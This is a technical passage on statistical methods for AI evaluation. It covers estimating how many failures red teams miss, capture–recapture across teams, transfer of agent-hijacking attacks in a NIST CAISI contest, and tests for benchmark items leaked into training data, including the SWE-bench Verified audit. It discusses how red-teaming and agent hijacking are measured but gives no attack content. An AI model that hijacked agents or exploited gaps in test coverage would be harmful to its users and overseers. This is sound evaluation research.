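The method was tested on records of coding agents at work, where at most 21% of the sessions contained a failure and the failures fell into 538 categories. In simulated tests, it needed 3,045 sessions on average just to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Cheaper automatic labels reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896 but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943.

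The bound protects against repeated checking, but it still requires independent tasks from the same distribution as real use, or from one that differs in a known way. Replayed sessions would count as tests without a new failure and lower the bound, just as they lower the Good–Turing estimate. Red teams also tend to choose attacks because they are unlike ordinary use. A low estimate from a red team's log therefore suggests that the team's current approach is finding few new failures, but users may still find others.

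A low chance of a new failure doesn't mean that few failures remain, either. The Good–Turing estimate measures weighted coverage, in which common failures count for more than rare ones. A remaining chance of 10% could come from one failure or from a thousand very rare ones. Chao's estimator, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes as a lower bound on the number of missing species, compares the failures seen once with those seen twice:

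unseen failures ≥ (failures seen once)² / (2 × failures seen twice)

In the example with 15 answers, three meanings occur once and two occur twice, which gives a lower bound of 9/4, or about 2.3, unseen meanings. But Vipulanandan and colleagues constructed the example with 21 unseen meanings, so the bound can be far below the true number.

### When two teams find the same failures

Capture–recapture is another way to estimate the total number of failures. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of a second catch are marked. In red-teaming, two teams test the same system separately and compare the failures they found.

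Suppose one team finds 30 failures, the other finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30 failures, or 40%. If it found the same share of all failures, its 40 are 40% of the total, so there are about 100:

total = (30 × 40) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 distinct failures, so the unweighted coverage is about 58%. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 130 for the total number of failures.

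If both teams start from the same prompt library and the overlap rises to 24, the formula gives a total of 50. The teams find fewer distinct failures, 46 instead of 58, but their estimated coverage rises to 92%. The interval also narrows to about 46–55, so the biased result looks more precise than the unbiased one.

Evaluators can detect this problem if they record where each finding came from. If 22 of the 24 shared failures came from the library, they can set those aside and compare the rest. The teams then have 8 and 18 failures with 2 in common, which implies 72 failures outside the library and 94 in total. An estimate based on an overlap of two is very rough, but it suggests that the earlier estimate of 50 was probably far too low.

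A third team with different staff, tools and prompts provides another check. If comparing the two original teams gives an estimated total of 50, but comparing either of them with the third gives about 100, the original teams probably have something in common that increases their overlap. Agreement among all three estimates is less informative, since all three teams may have read the same papers.

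In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, the variants a red-teamer chose had much higher success rates than the random ones, but the two sets ranked ten combinations of model and domain in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the red-teamer's choices made attacks on the same weak points more effective rather than uncovering new kinds of vulnerability. This may be true, but both sets used the same 67 components, so they had little chance of finding different weaknesses, and their agreement is poor evidence that few other weaknesses exist.

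Even teams that share nothing will overlap more than the formula assumes if some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 400 failures, and each team has a 60% chance of finding any one of 40 easy failures and a 4% chance of finding any one of the other 360. Each team will find about 38 failures, and they will have about 15 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 100, a quarter of the true number. Keeping the teams apart therefore isn't enough, and the estimate is best read as a rough minimum when the failures differ greatly in difficulty.

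Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite bias. Suppose one team concentrates on cyber attacks and finds 24 failures there and 6 in biology, while the other finds 8 in cyber and 32 in biology. In each field, 4 of these failures are found by both teams. Pooling the fields gives an estimate of 30 × 40 / 8 = 150 failures, but calculating them separately gives 48 for each field, or 96 in total. The pooled estimate is higher because each team spent little time in the other's field and missed many of the failures there, which reduced the overlap. If the teams never test the same field, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no finite estimate.

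Evaluators should therefore record how much effort each team spent in each field and calculate the totals separately. If they want full coverage as well as an estimate, they can divide most of the work between the two teams and have both test the rest without seeing each other's results.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Attacks that work on several models create a similar counting problem. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. Participants found at least one successful attack against every model, though the number of successes differed sharply between models.

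The organisers and their partners then tested the successful attacks in other scenarios and against other models. Some families of attacks often succeeded there too, possibly because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. If one such family succeeds against ten models in five scenarios, the log can show 50 successes that all come from one weakness. The number of attempts in the contest therefore does not measure how many different weaknesses the participants found. CAISI does not report how many attack families there were or how often they transferred.

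Attacks that succeeded on the more robust models were especially likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. This makes robust models useful for finding attacks that threaten many systems. It also means that an attack's failure against a robust model is little evidence that it will fail against a weaker one.

Part of this asymmetry would occur even if the models had no weakness in common. Suppose 1% of attacks break a robust model and 30% break a weak one, independently. Then 30% of the attacks that break the robust model will also break the weak one, but only 1% of those that break the weak model will also break the robust one. To find out whether the models share a weakness, an evaluator should also test the weak model with attacks that failed against the robust one. If these work as often as the attacks that broke the robust model, the transfer reflects the weak model's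 general vulnerability. If they work much less often, the models' results are dependent, and successes against both should not count as two separate discoveries.

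## Tests for benchmark items that leaked into training data

When benchmark items leak into training data that several models share, those models can all pass the same items. A single leak can therefore raise many results at once, just as a shared weakness can make several models fail under the same attacks.

### One leak behind many right answers

When a file of benchmark items leaks into a training crawl, a model's scores on those items rise together, and scores on the same items rise in every model trained on that crawl.

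Suppose a benchmark has 500 items in ten files of 50. Without a leak, a model would pass 60% of the items, but it passes 90% of the items in any file it saw in training.

| Files leaked | Expected score | Naive half-width | Clustered half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 60% | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 3 of 10 | 69% | 4.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 10 of 10 | 90% | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |

With three leaked files, accuracy differs between files, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.09 and a design effect of 5.3. The clustered error bar runs from about 60% to 78%, so it only just reaches the score the model would have had without the leak. If the benchmark had 100 such files and 30 of them leaked, the bar would run from 66% to 72% and exclude that score. Clustering corrects the bar's width but not the 9-point shift in its centre caused by the leak, so more data of the same kind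 would narrow the bar around the wrong value.

If all ten files leak, they no longer differ in exposure, so the dependence disappears from the model's results. The bias, however, is at its largest.

If two models saw the same three files, most of the gain cancels when an analyst subtracts one model's scores from the other's, but if only one model saw them, that model leads by 9 points without being better. Q3, the residual correlation between two items, doesn't distinguish such a leak from a narrow skill, so evaluators need tests aimed at leaks.

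### How much repeated copies raise a score

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how test set leakage affects scores. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on data that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems. Scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set for up to ten copies, but jumped to the top of the scale at around 100.

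The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. When the team reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, the success rate fell to between 0% and 0.04%, the same as for clean models.

A leak changes the probabilities that a model assigns to the test text much earlier than it changes the model's score. Schaeffer and colleagues used a series of clean models to estimate the lowest average prediction error on the MATH solutions that any amount of computation could achieve without a leak. Including a single copy of the test set in the training data took almost all of their models below that limit. This suggests that a test based on probabilities could detect a leak too small to affect the score. But the team could compare each model with a clean version of itself, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

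The size of the bias also depends on the sampling temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models whose training data held ten copies or fewer. Each sampled token is another chance to depart from the memorised solution, so scores fell most on problems with long solutions. Further training on fresh text also reduced the bias.

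The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to large models. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data, far more than a benchmark is likely to occupy in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The clean models also solved almost none of the problems, so the experiment can't show how much a leak would raise the score of a model that could solve half of them without it.

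### The order of the items

Most benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. If a model assigns an unusually high probability to that order, it has probably trained on the benchmark file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a test with a controlled false-alarm rate, which earlier methods lacked.

Like the Good–Turing estimate, the test relies on exchangeability. The analyst joins all the items into one text and computes its log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A model that has memorised the file will assign a higher probability to the start of item 67 when item 66 comes just before it. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base showed this kind of memory in its output when it answered one HumanEval problem and continued with the next four.

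The analyst then shuffles the items many times, calculates the log-likelihood of each shuffled text and compares these values with the one for the published order:

p = (shuffles with a higher log-likelihood than the published order + 1) / (shuffles + 1)

If three of 99 shuffles have a higher log-likelihood than the published order, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. If no shuffle scored higher, p would be 0.01, and if 49 did, it would be 0.50.

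Without a leak, the published order is as arbitrary as the other 99, so it is equally likely to take any rank and has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. An analyst who reports a leak whenever p is at most 0.05 will therefore wrongly report one for about 5% of clean models, regardless of their size or capability.

A test with 99 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.01. Someone who tests 50 benchmarks and divides the 5% threshold by 50 needs a p-value of 0.001 or less, which takes at least 999 shuffles. The model must process the whole benchmark again for each shuffle.

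Oren and colleagues therefore also propose a version that splits the file into shards, which are runs of neighbouring items. The analyst shuffles the items only within each shard, then subtracts the average log-likelihood of the shuffled versions from the log-likelihood of the published order. Without a leak, these differences should average zero across the shards. The analyst uses a t-test, which compares an average with its standard error, to check whether the average difference is reliably above zero.

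Suppose 1,000 items form 50 shards of 20, and the differences average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is 4/√50, or 0.57, so the average is 2.1 standard errors above zero and p is about 0.02. If the average were 4 instead, p would be about 3 in a billion. Using 50 shuffles per shard takes about as much computation as shuffling the whole file 50 times, but in the simple version, 50 shuffles could not produce a p-value below 0.02. The published order also only has to do better than average in most shards, rather than better than nearly every shuffle. However, the guarantee becomes approximate, and its proof assumes that the items are independent.

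The analyst needs the model's probabilities for any text they supply, but not its weights or training data, so a service that returns only generated text is not enough. The leaked copy must also have kept the items in their published order, at least in long stretches. If the crawl picked up only single questions from forum posts, or only the textbook the questions came from, training on that text does not make the published order more probable than a shuffled one.

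The test also requires the published order to be arbitrary. If ten variants of one template are adjacent, even a model that never saw the benchmark will predict the second variant more easily when it follows the first, so it will assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did.

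The team trained a model on planted test sets, and the sharded version of the test gave p-values below 1 in 10 billion for every set that appeared at least ten times in the training data. They found little evidence of pervasive leaks in four widely used open models across eight public benchmarks. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, later applied the same test with a threshold of 0.001 and reported contamination for every model except one. The two results don't conflict because they cover different models and datasets. The positive results prove a leak only where the published order of the benchmark items is arbitrary.

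### Too few surprising words

A leak of single items leaves no order to test, so the analyst has to look for traces in the probabilities of each item. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the observation that most unfamiliar texts contain a few words the model didn't expect. If the model has trained on the text, even its oddest words should have a moderate probability. Their measure, Min-K% Prob, is the average log-probability of the least probable k% of tokens:

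Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The sum includes only the least probable k% of tokens, and E is their number. The team uses k = 20, so in a text of ten tokens, only the two least probable count. If their probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05, the measure is −2.65, and if they are 0.01 and 0.001, it is −5.76. A higher value suggests the model has seen the text.

Shi and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On old and new Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72. In another experiment, they inserted 200 items from each of four datasets into a small training corpus and trained a Llama model further on it. The AUC for these items averaged 0.86.

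The average log-probability of the whole text had an AUC of 0.84 on the same items, so concentrating on the surprising words added little. Training settings mattered far more. When the team cut the learning rate (which controls how strongly each text changes the model) by a factor of ten, the AUC for the reading test BoolQ fell from 0.91 to 0.64. In a 2026 comparison, *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Min-K% Prob had an average AUC between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on text length.

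A high value can also mean that a text is easy to predict. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen texts made of common words as training data. A successor, Min-K%++, adjusts each token's probability to account for the other tokens the model could have produced at that point. This adjustment requires the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary, and closed models don't provide these probabilities.

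### Pooling weak signals

An AUC of 0.56 is nearly useless for judging one item, but it can be enough to judge a whole benchmark. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow normal curves with the same spread, this AUC means seen items average about 0.21 standard deviations higher. With 1,000 items of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.045 standard deviations. The difference is 4.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about once in a million tests.

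*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) builds a test on this principle. The owner of a dataset supplies the suspect texts and a comparison set from the same source that the model can't have seen. The analyst calculates many membership scores for each text, including the likelihood measures above. A regression on part of both sets then estimates how to weight them, because some scores work better on one kind of text than another. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) writes the result as a simple weighted sum:

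combined score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ

Finally, the analyst tests whether the suspect texts have higher combined scores than the comparison texts. With sets of 1,000 texts, the p-values for parts of Pythia-12B's known training data were always below 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) extends the method to long documents and collections. It divides each text into paragraphs, calculates ten scores for each, and uses 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn how to combine the scores. Because it then treats the paragraph scores as an unordered set, this kind of test can detect leaked items whose order was shuffled, which the exchangeability test would miss.

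The hard part of these tests is getting a good comparison set. A benchmark's makers can provide one by keeping a random portion of the items private. Scores on the public and private items will then differ only by chance or because the model has seen the public ones. If the makers write the comparison items later or in another style, those differences may also affect the scores.

Pooling also assumes that the items are independent. If the 1,000 items in each set came from 100 templates, and the membership scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The difference would then shrink from 4.8 standard errors to 2.5, a result expected by chance about once in 150 tests.

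### Scores on rewritten and fresh items

None of the methods so far measures how much a leak raised the score. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore defines contamination by its effect. A model is contaminated on a benchmark if it scores higher there than its score on a similar reference benchmark would predict, based on how other models score on the two.

The prediction comes from a group of reference models' scores on both tests. The analyst ranks the scores on each test and pairs those of equal rank, so the fifth-best score on the reference benchmark corresponds to the fifth-best on the original. A smooth curve through these pairs converts any score on one test into an expected score on the other. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark, which corresponds to an expected 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, an excess of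 35 points. Subtracting one score from the other would give an excess of only 12 points, because the original test is harder.

ConStat then repeats the calculation with random resamples of the reference models and items. The spread of the results gives a p-value, which is 0.01% in this illustration.

The meaning of an excess depends on the reference benchmark. An excess over reworded versions of the same questions shows that the model has memorised exact wording. If the reference contains new questions of the same kind, an excess shows that the gain is limited to the original questions and their paraphrases. A different benchmark for the same task gives the weakest evidence, because the two tests may differ in other ways. For example, the small model Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on another mathematics test predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format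 caused the gap, since GSM8K lets the model reason before it answers and the other test doesn't.

In experiments with known leaks, the estimated excess closely matched the true one (r² = 0.94). Mistral-7B-v0.1 scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its results on new questions predicted. Llama-3-70B had an excess of nearly 7 points on ARC. None of the 20 reference models had a significant excess when compared against reworded questions, so memorisation of the wording doesn't explain these gains.

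Because ConStat defines contamination by its effect, it can detect a leak that a developer has hidden from likelihood tests by training on reworded items. The model will still do worse on new questions unless the training made it better at the task. ConStat also detects inflation that doesn't come from training data. The top three models of their size on the Open LLM Leaderboard each had an excess of about 9 points on GSM8K, and Dekoninck and colleagues think selection could be the reason. If thousands of models compete, the leaders will include some that did unusually well on those particular questions. So an excess is a good reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't prove that a developer trained on the test.

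This comparison can miss leaks from a crawl that the models share. If a leak raised every reference model's score by 10 points, the curve would include those 10 points, and another model with the same gain would show no excess. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that they measure contamination only relative to the reference models. They check each reference model against the others, which can reveal a single contaminated model but not a leak that affected them all equally.

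ConStat's p-values may also be too small, because the test resamples items and models individually and so ignores dependence among items that share a template and among models from the same family.

### Planting known items

Benchmark makers and model developers can both make leaks easier to detect by planting items in advance. With *DyePack*, benchmark makers add marked samples to the test file, each with a randomly chosen target answer. A clean model, one that hasn't trained on the file, can match these answers only by luck, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated exactly. The check doesn't require probabilities from the model. With eight marks and ten possible answers each, for example, a clean model will match four or more only about 0.5% of the time.

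*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for correcting the score as well as detecting the leak, which requires the developer's cooperation. Before training, the developer randomly chooses some test items, adds a known number of copies of each to the training data and keeps other items out. After training, the developer calculates a measure such as Min-K%++ for both groups and fits a curve that converts it into the probability that an item leaked. Because the items are chosen at random, the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in whether the model trained on them.

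The aim is to estimate what the same model would have scored without the leak. Here is an invented test with five items. The last column gives a second model's estimate of how hard each item is.

| Item | Result | Probability that it leaked | Chance of a pass without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | pass | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | pass | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | fail | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | fail | 0.1 | 0.2 |

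The uncorrected score is 60%. Downweighting weights each item by the probability that it did not leak, which reduces the score to 1.2/3.0, or 40%. Imputation ignores the results and averages the predictions in the last column, which gives 42%. The combined method weights each item's actual result by the probability that the item is clean, weights its prediction by the probability that it leaked, and adds the two. Item 1 counts as 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37 instead of 1, and the average over all five items is 39%.

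Wei and colleagues tested these methods on Hubble, a set of language models that come in pairs. One model in each pair trained on planted test items and the other on the same data without them, so the clean model provides the score that a correction should recover. They simulated tests of 500 items in which 30% had leaked. These are the typical errors on MMLU, in percentage points:

| Leaked items | Copies | No correction | Downweighting | Imputation | Combined |
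|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random | 16 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random | 64 or 256 | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy | 64 or 256 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 64 or 256 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard | 64 or 256 | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

The combined method works very well when the leaked items are a random or typical selection. If only easy items leaked, correcting the score makes it much less accurate, because the model would have passed most of them anyway. If only hard items leaked, every method leaves an error of at least 10 points. A developer with a real leak may not know which case applies, so reporting both the corrected and uncorrected scores would be sensible.

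Only about ten planted items, in varying numbers of copies, were enough to fit the curve for downweighting. Predicting what scores would have been without a leak took several hundred clean items. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as items from the benchmark itself, so a developer might be able to correct scores on tests that didn't exist when training began.

The evidence comes from simulations with exact copies, but real leaks also include paraphrases and partial copies. Downweighting also reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 3.6 in the five-item example even if the items are otherwise independent. The corrected score therefore needs a wider error bar as well as a new centre.

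### The SWE-bench Verified audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a leading benchmark of 500 programming tasks, partly because of leaks. Hidden tests check a model's solution to each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the first warning came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a specific parameter name that the task description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information from the project's release notes, where the name appears.

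OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach. One automated judge rated how much specific information each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Staff reviewed the strongest examples. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word when given a task's number and a rough description. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task's description and the official fix, including line numbers, from the task's number alone.

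This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, because guessing an exact comment is very unlikely. But the post gives examples and no rate, so we can't calculate how many of the 500 tasks leaked or how far the scores were inflated. The 31 suspicious tasks would be worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). The effect could therefore be large, but the post doesn't establish that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory.

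The exchangeability test would probably have missed much of this leak. The tasks come from public code and release notes, and a model can train on those without training on the benchmark file in its published order. The material is also a common cause in both senses, since three companies' models had trained on it and one set of release notes may help with several tasks from the same project.

Faulty tests increased the advantage that models gained from the leak. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark's 500). Many of the flawed tests reject correct solutions that don't follow unstated details of the official fix. A model that has seen the fix can supply those details and pass tests that an equally capable model will fail without them.

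OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its procedure had found fewer and milder leaks and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that a further audit judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken.

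## When contamination tests miss leaks or raise false alarms

Contamination tests can report a leak in a clean benchmark, and they can miss a real one. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) applied three tests to 25 models. The tests were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). Many cases involve the same datasets and closely related models, so they amount to far fewer than 335 independent trials. But the tests fail often enough that an evaluator needs to know how much to trust their results.

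### False alarms, power and AUROC

A test's false-alarm rate is the share of clean benchmarks in which it reports a leak, and its power is the share of leaked benchmarks in which it reports one. Power depends on the size of the leak, so a test that detects most large leaks can still miss nearly all small ones.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of clean items and 15% of leaked ones. In a clean benchmark with 500 independent items, it flags 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 6.7. If an evaluator reports a leak at 62 or more flags, the false-alarm rate is a little under 5%. If the items come in clusters that quadruple the variance of the flag count (a design effect of 4), the standard deviation doubles, and the cutoff has to rise to about 72 to keep the same false-alarm rate.

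| Benchmark of 500 items | Expected flags | Excess in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leaked, independent | 75 | 3.7 | 95% |
| 20% leaked, independent | 55 | 0.7 | 18% |
| All leaked, design effect of 4 | 75 | 1.9 | 57% |
| 20% leaked, design effect of 4 | 55 | 0.4 | 11% |

Dependence among items therefore weakens the tests meant to detect leaks, and leaks are one source of that dependence. An evaluator who overlooks the clusters and keeps the cutoff at 62 will instead have a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

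A negative result from a weak test is little evidence that a benchmark is clean. The test comes back negative 82% of the time when 20% of the items have leaked, and 95% of the time when none have. A negative result therefore multiplies the odds of a 20% leak by only 0.82/0.95, or 0.86. It cuts the odds of a complete leak by a factor of about 20.

Research papers usually describe a detector by its AUROC (the AUC used above), which measures how well it distinguishes individual leaked items from clean ones. AUROC does not measure the false-alarm rate or power of a test on a whole benchmark. This detector has an AUROC of only 0.525, yet it detects a complete leak of 500 independent items 95% of the time.

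### How small a leak can a test detect?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, derive a limit that applies to every possible test of a given set of results. They assume that the result for an item, such as a flag or a score, follows one distribution if the item is clean and another if it leaked. Let r be the probability of a result for a leaked item divided by its probability for a clean one. The separability s (the paper writes ρ, the symbol used here for the intraclass correlation) is given by

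s² = average of (r − 1)² over clean items

In the example, r is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 for a flag and 0.85/0.90 = 0.94 for no flag. This makes s² about 0.028 and s about 0.17. If α is the share of items that leaked and m is the number of items, detection depends on the product

α × s × √m

The product is 3.7 for a complete leak of 500 items and 0.7 for a leak of 20%, the same values as the standard errors in the table. When it is close to zero, no analysis of the results can do much better than guessing. Because m, the number of items, is under a square root, finding a leak half as large takes four times as many items.

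The limit also has an exact form:

power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½ × √[(1 + α²s²)^m − 1]

For the 20% leak, this gives a maximum power of 48%, so no analysis of the same flags could find the leak even half the time. The bound is loose, because the best test of independent flags is to count them, and that has a power of 18%. To detect the leak more reliably, the evaluator needs more items or a better detector.

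The limit assumes that the evaluator samples items independently and that the two distributions stay the same whatever share of the benchmark leaked. Training on leaked items must therefore not change the model's behaviour on clean ones. The limit also applies only to results that a clean item could produce. If a model reproduces a secret marker that it could have learned only from the benchmark file, one item is enough to detect the leak. If a leak leaves no trace in the results, s is zero and no number of items will reveal it.

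### Calibrating an audit before reading its result

Most detectors don't use all the information in a model's output, so Shihab and colleagues define an efficacy, e, for each detector. It is the difference between the average scores of leaked and clean items, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores, and it can't exceed s. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, a normal approximation gives the number of items needed:

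m ≈ [2.49 / (α × e)]²

The detector in the example has an efficacy of 0.17. For 80% power, it needs about 220 independent items to find a complete leak and about 5,600 to find a leak of 20% of the benchmark. With 500 independent items, the smallest leak it can find at that power is about 67%. If the design effect is 4, the 500 items are equivalent to only 125 independent ones, too few to find even a complete leak with 80% power.

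To measure a detector's efficacy, the evaluator needs items that the model has certainly trained on and matched items that it has not. Shihab and colleagues divide these by source into three parts. The evaluator uses the first to choose the detector and the second to measure its efficacy and calculate the audit's power. The evaluator runs the audit only after these steps, using fresh clean items from the third part for comparison.

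These clean items also add sampling error. If the 10% flag rate in the example came from 250 clean items, the 500 audited items would give only as much precision as 1/(1/500 + 1/250), or about 167, items would if the flag rate were known exactly. The excess for a complete leak would fall from 3.7 standard errors to 2.2.

The procedure also requires four checks. A classifier given only the text must not be able to tell leaked items from clean ones. Clean items must have similar scores in clean and contaminated versions of the model. The score distributions must not shift as the leaked share changes. The count m must be the number of clusters of items with a common source, not the number of single items or responses.

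In the paper's own tests, the formula for m prescribed too few items in all nine comparisons that passed the text-only check, and the actual power was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. The measured efficacies were fairly stable, so Shihab and colleagues suspect that the normal approximation is inaccurate for the small samples the formula prescribed. Simulating the complete test on the calibration data worked better. The sample sizes it recommended gave a power between 78.5% and 92% in eight of the comparisons, and it gave no recommendation for the ninth.

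They also propose a lower bound on the share of items that leaked. The bound never rose above zero in audits of 512 items, and they estimate that confirming a leak of 10% to 20% would take between 3,500 and 79,000 items in each group. They acknowledge that a bound of zero is therefore uninformative at ordinary benchmark sizes.

Power also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues trained a small Pythia model on 200 reading questions, with four copies of each, and compared it with a version trained on none of them. Exact copies shifted the detector's score by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and questions with shuffled words by 0.44. Training on the answers alone had no measurable effect (−0.01). The four conditions differed in how much text the model saw, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the differences hold, detecting paraphrases takes about twice as many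 items as detecting exact copies, and an audit calibrated on exact copies is of little use for detecting leaked answers.

The main practical obstacle is that outside auditors of a closed model rarely have items they know were in its training data, which they need to calculate the audit's power. The experiments also used small, older models, so the results may not apply to current ones.

### When the comparison set differs

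Many contamination tests compare suspect items with clean ones. If the two sets differ in date, topic or style, the test may detect that difference instead of a leak.

WikiMIA, a standard collection for testing detectors, compares Wikipedia articles old enough to be in a model's training data with articles about later events. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trained a classifier that sorted about 86% of the texts into the correct group without access to the model under test. The AUC of 0.72 that Shi and colleagues reported for Min-K% Prob on old and new Wikipedia articles may therefore partly reflect the age of the articles.

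Differences within a single benchmark can have the same effect. Zarzecki and colleagues used LLM Dataset Inference to test three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They used a benchmark's training questions as the suspect texts and its test questions as the comparison texts. The method indicated a leak for MMLU and DROP at all three sizes, although the developers had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues think the training and test questions may differ in difficulty, style or construction. These six false alarms amount to two cases, each repeated three times, because the three models were tested on the same questions and had similar training.

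A related method uses a second language model to write comparison texts, so it doesn't need clean items. When the second model had only 2,000 documents to learn from, about the size of a typical benchmark, its texts were so unlike real ones that a classifier could easily tell them apart. The method missed all 16 sets that the audited models had trained on and raised false alarms on four of the 16 that they hadn't. When the second model was trained on nearly all the available data, the method detected seven of the 16 sets used in training and raised no false alarms.

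Overall accuracy can hide such failures. On OLMo 2, the same method had the most correct results of the three, 13 of 18, but it raised only one alarm. The other 12 correct results were for question sets the model had never seen, and a test that never raises an alarm would also get those right.

### Placebo comparisons

Braun, in a single-author preprint, requires the two sets to be exchangeable before the test is used. If nothing leaked, someone who reads an item must have no better than an even chance of telling which set it came from. Splitting a pool of items at random before training guarantees this. New questions written to match the old ones, or a held-out part of the same corpus, can come close. Sets from different dates or websites don't qualify. Most benchmarks have no suitable comparison set, so by this standard nobody can audit them with such a test.

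Braun's detector is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's accuracy is an unreliable way to allow for differences in the text. In simulations without a leak, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on how many features the text-only classifier used. With more features and the same amount of data, that classifier became less accurate, so the probe appeared to have an advantage.

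Braun uses a placebo comparison instead. It takes only reference items, which the model should never have seen, and divides them into two groups whose texts differ about as much as the suspect and reference sets do. If the probe can separate these groups, the reason must be the text. The test statistic compares the two results layer by layer through the network:

T = Σ weight × (accuracy on the real comparison − accuracy on the placebo)

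The weights add up to zero, so an advantage that is the same in every layer cancels out, and only a change from early to late layers counts.

Braun first tried this on two small Pythia models. On WikiMIA, the procedure gave no verdict because the text-only classifier had done so well. The placebo accuracy there varied by 13 to 29 percentage points between layers, although no leak could have caused this. Braun also made four comparisons between documents from Pythia's training data and held-out documents from the same sources. These sets were suitable because the text-only classifier was right only about half the time. All four results were negative, even though one group in each comparison was certainly in the training data. Braun expected this because the models had seen each document only about once.

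The last test used models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately trained on part of PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. Exchangeability holds by design because that part was chosen at random. One of Braun's four comparisons had a p-value of 0.0075, but it was for the model trained on 7 copies of the leaked items. Neither comparison with 50 copies was significant.

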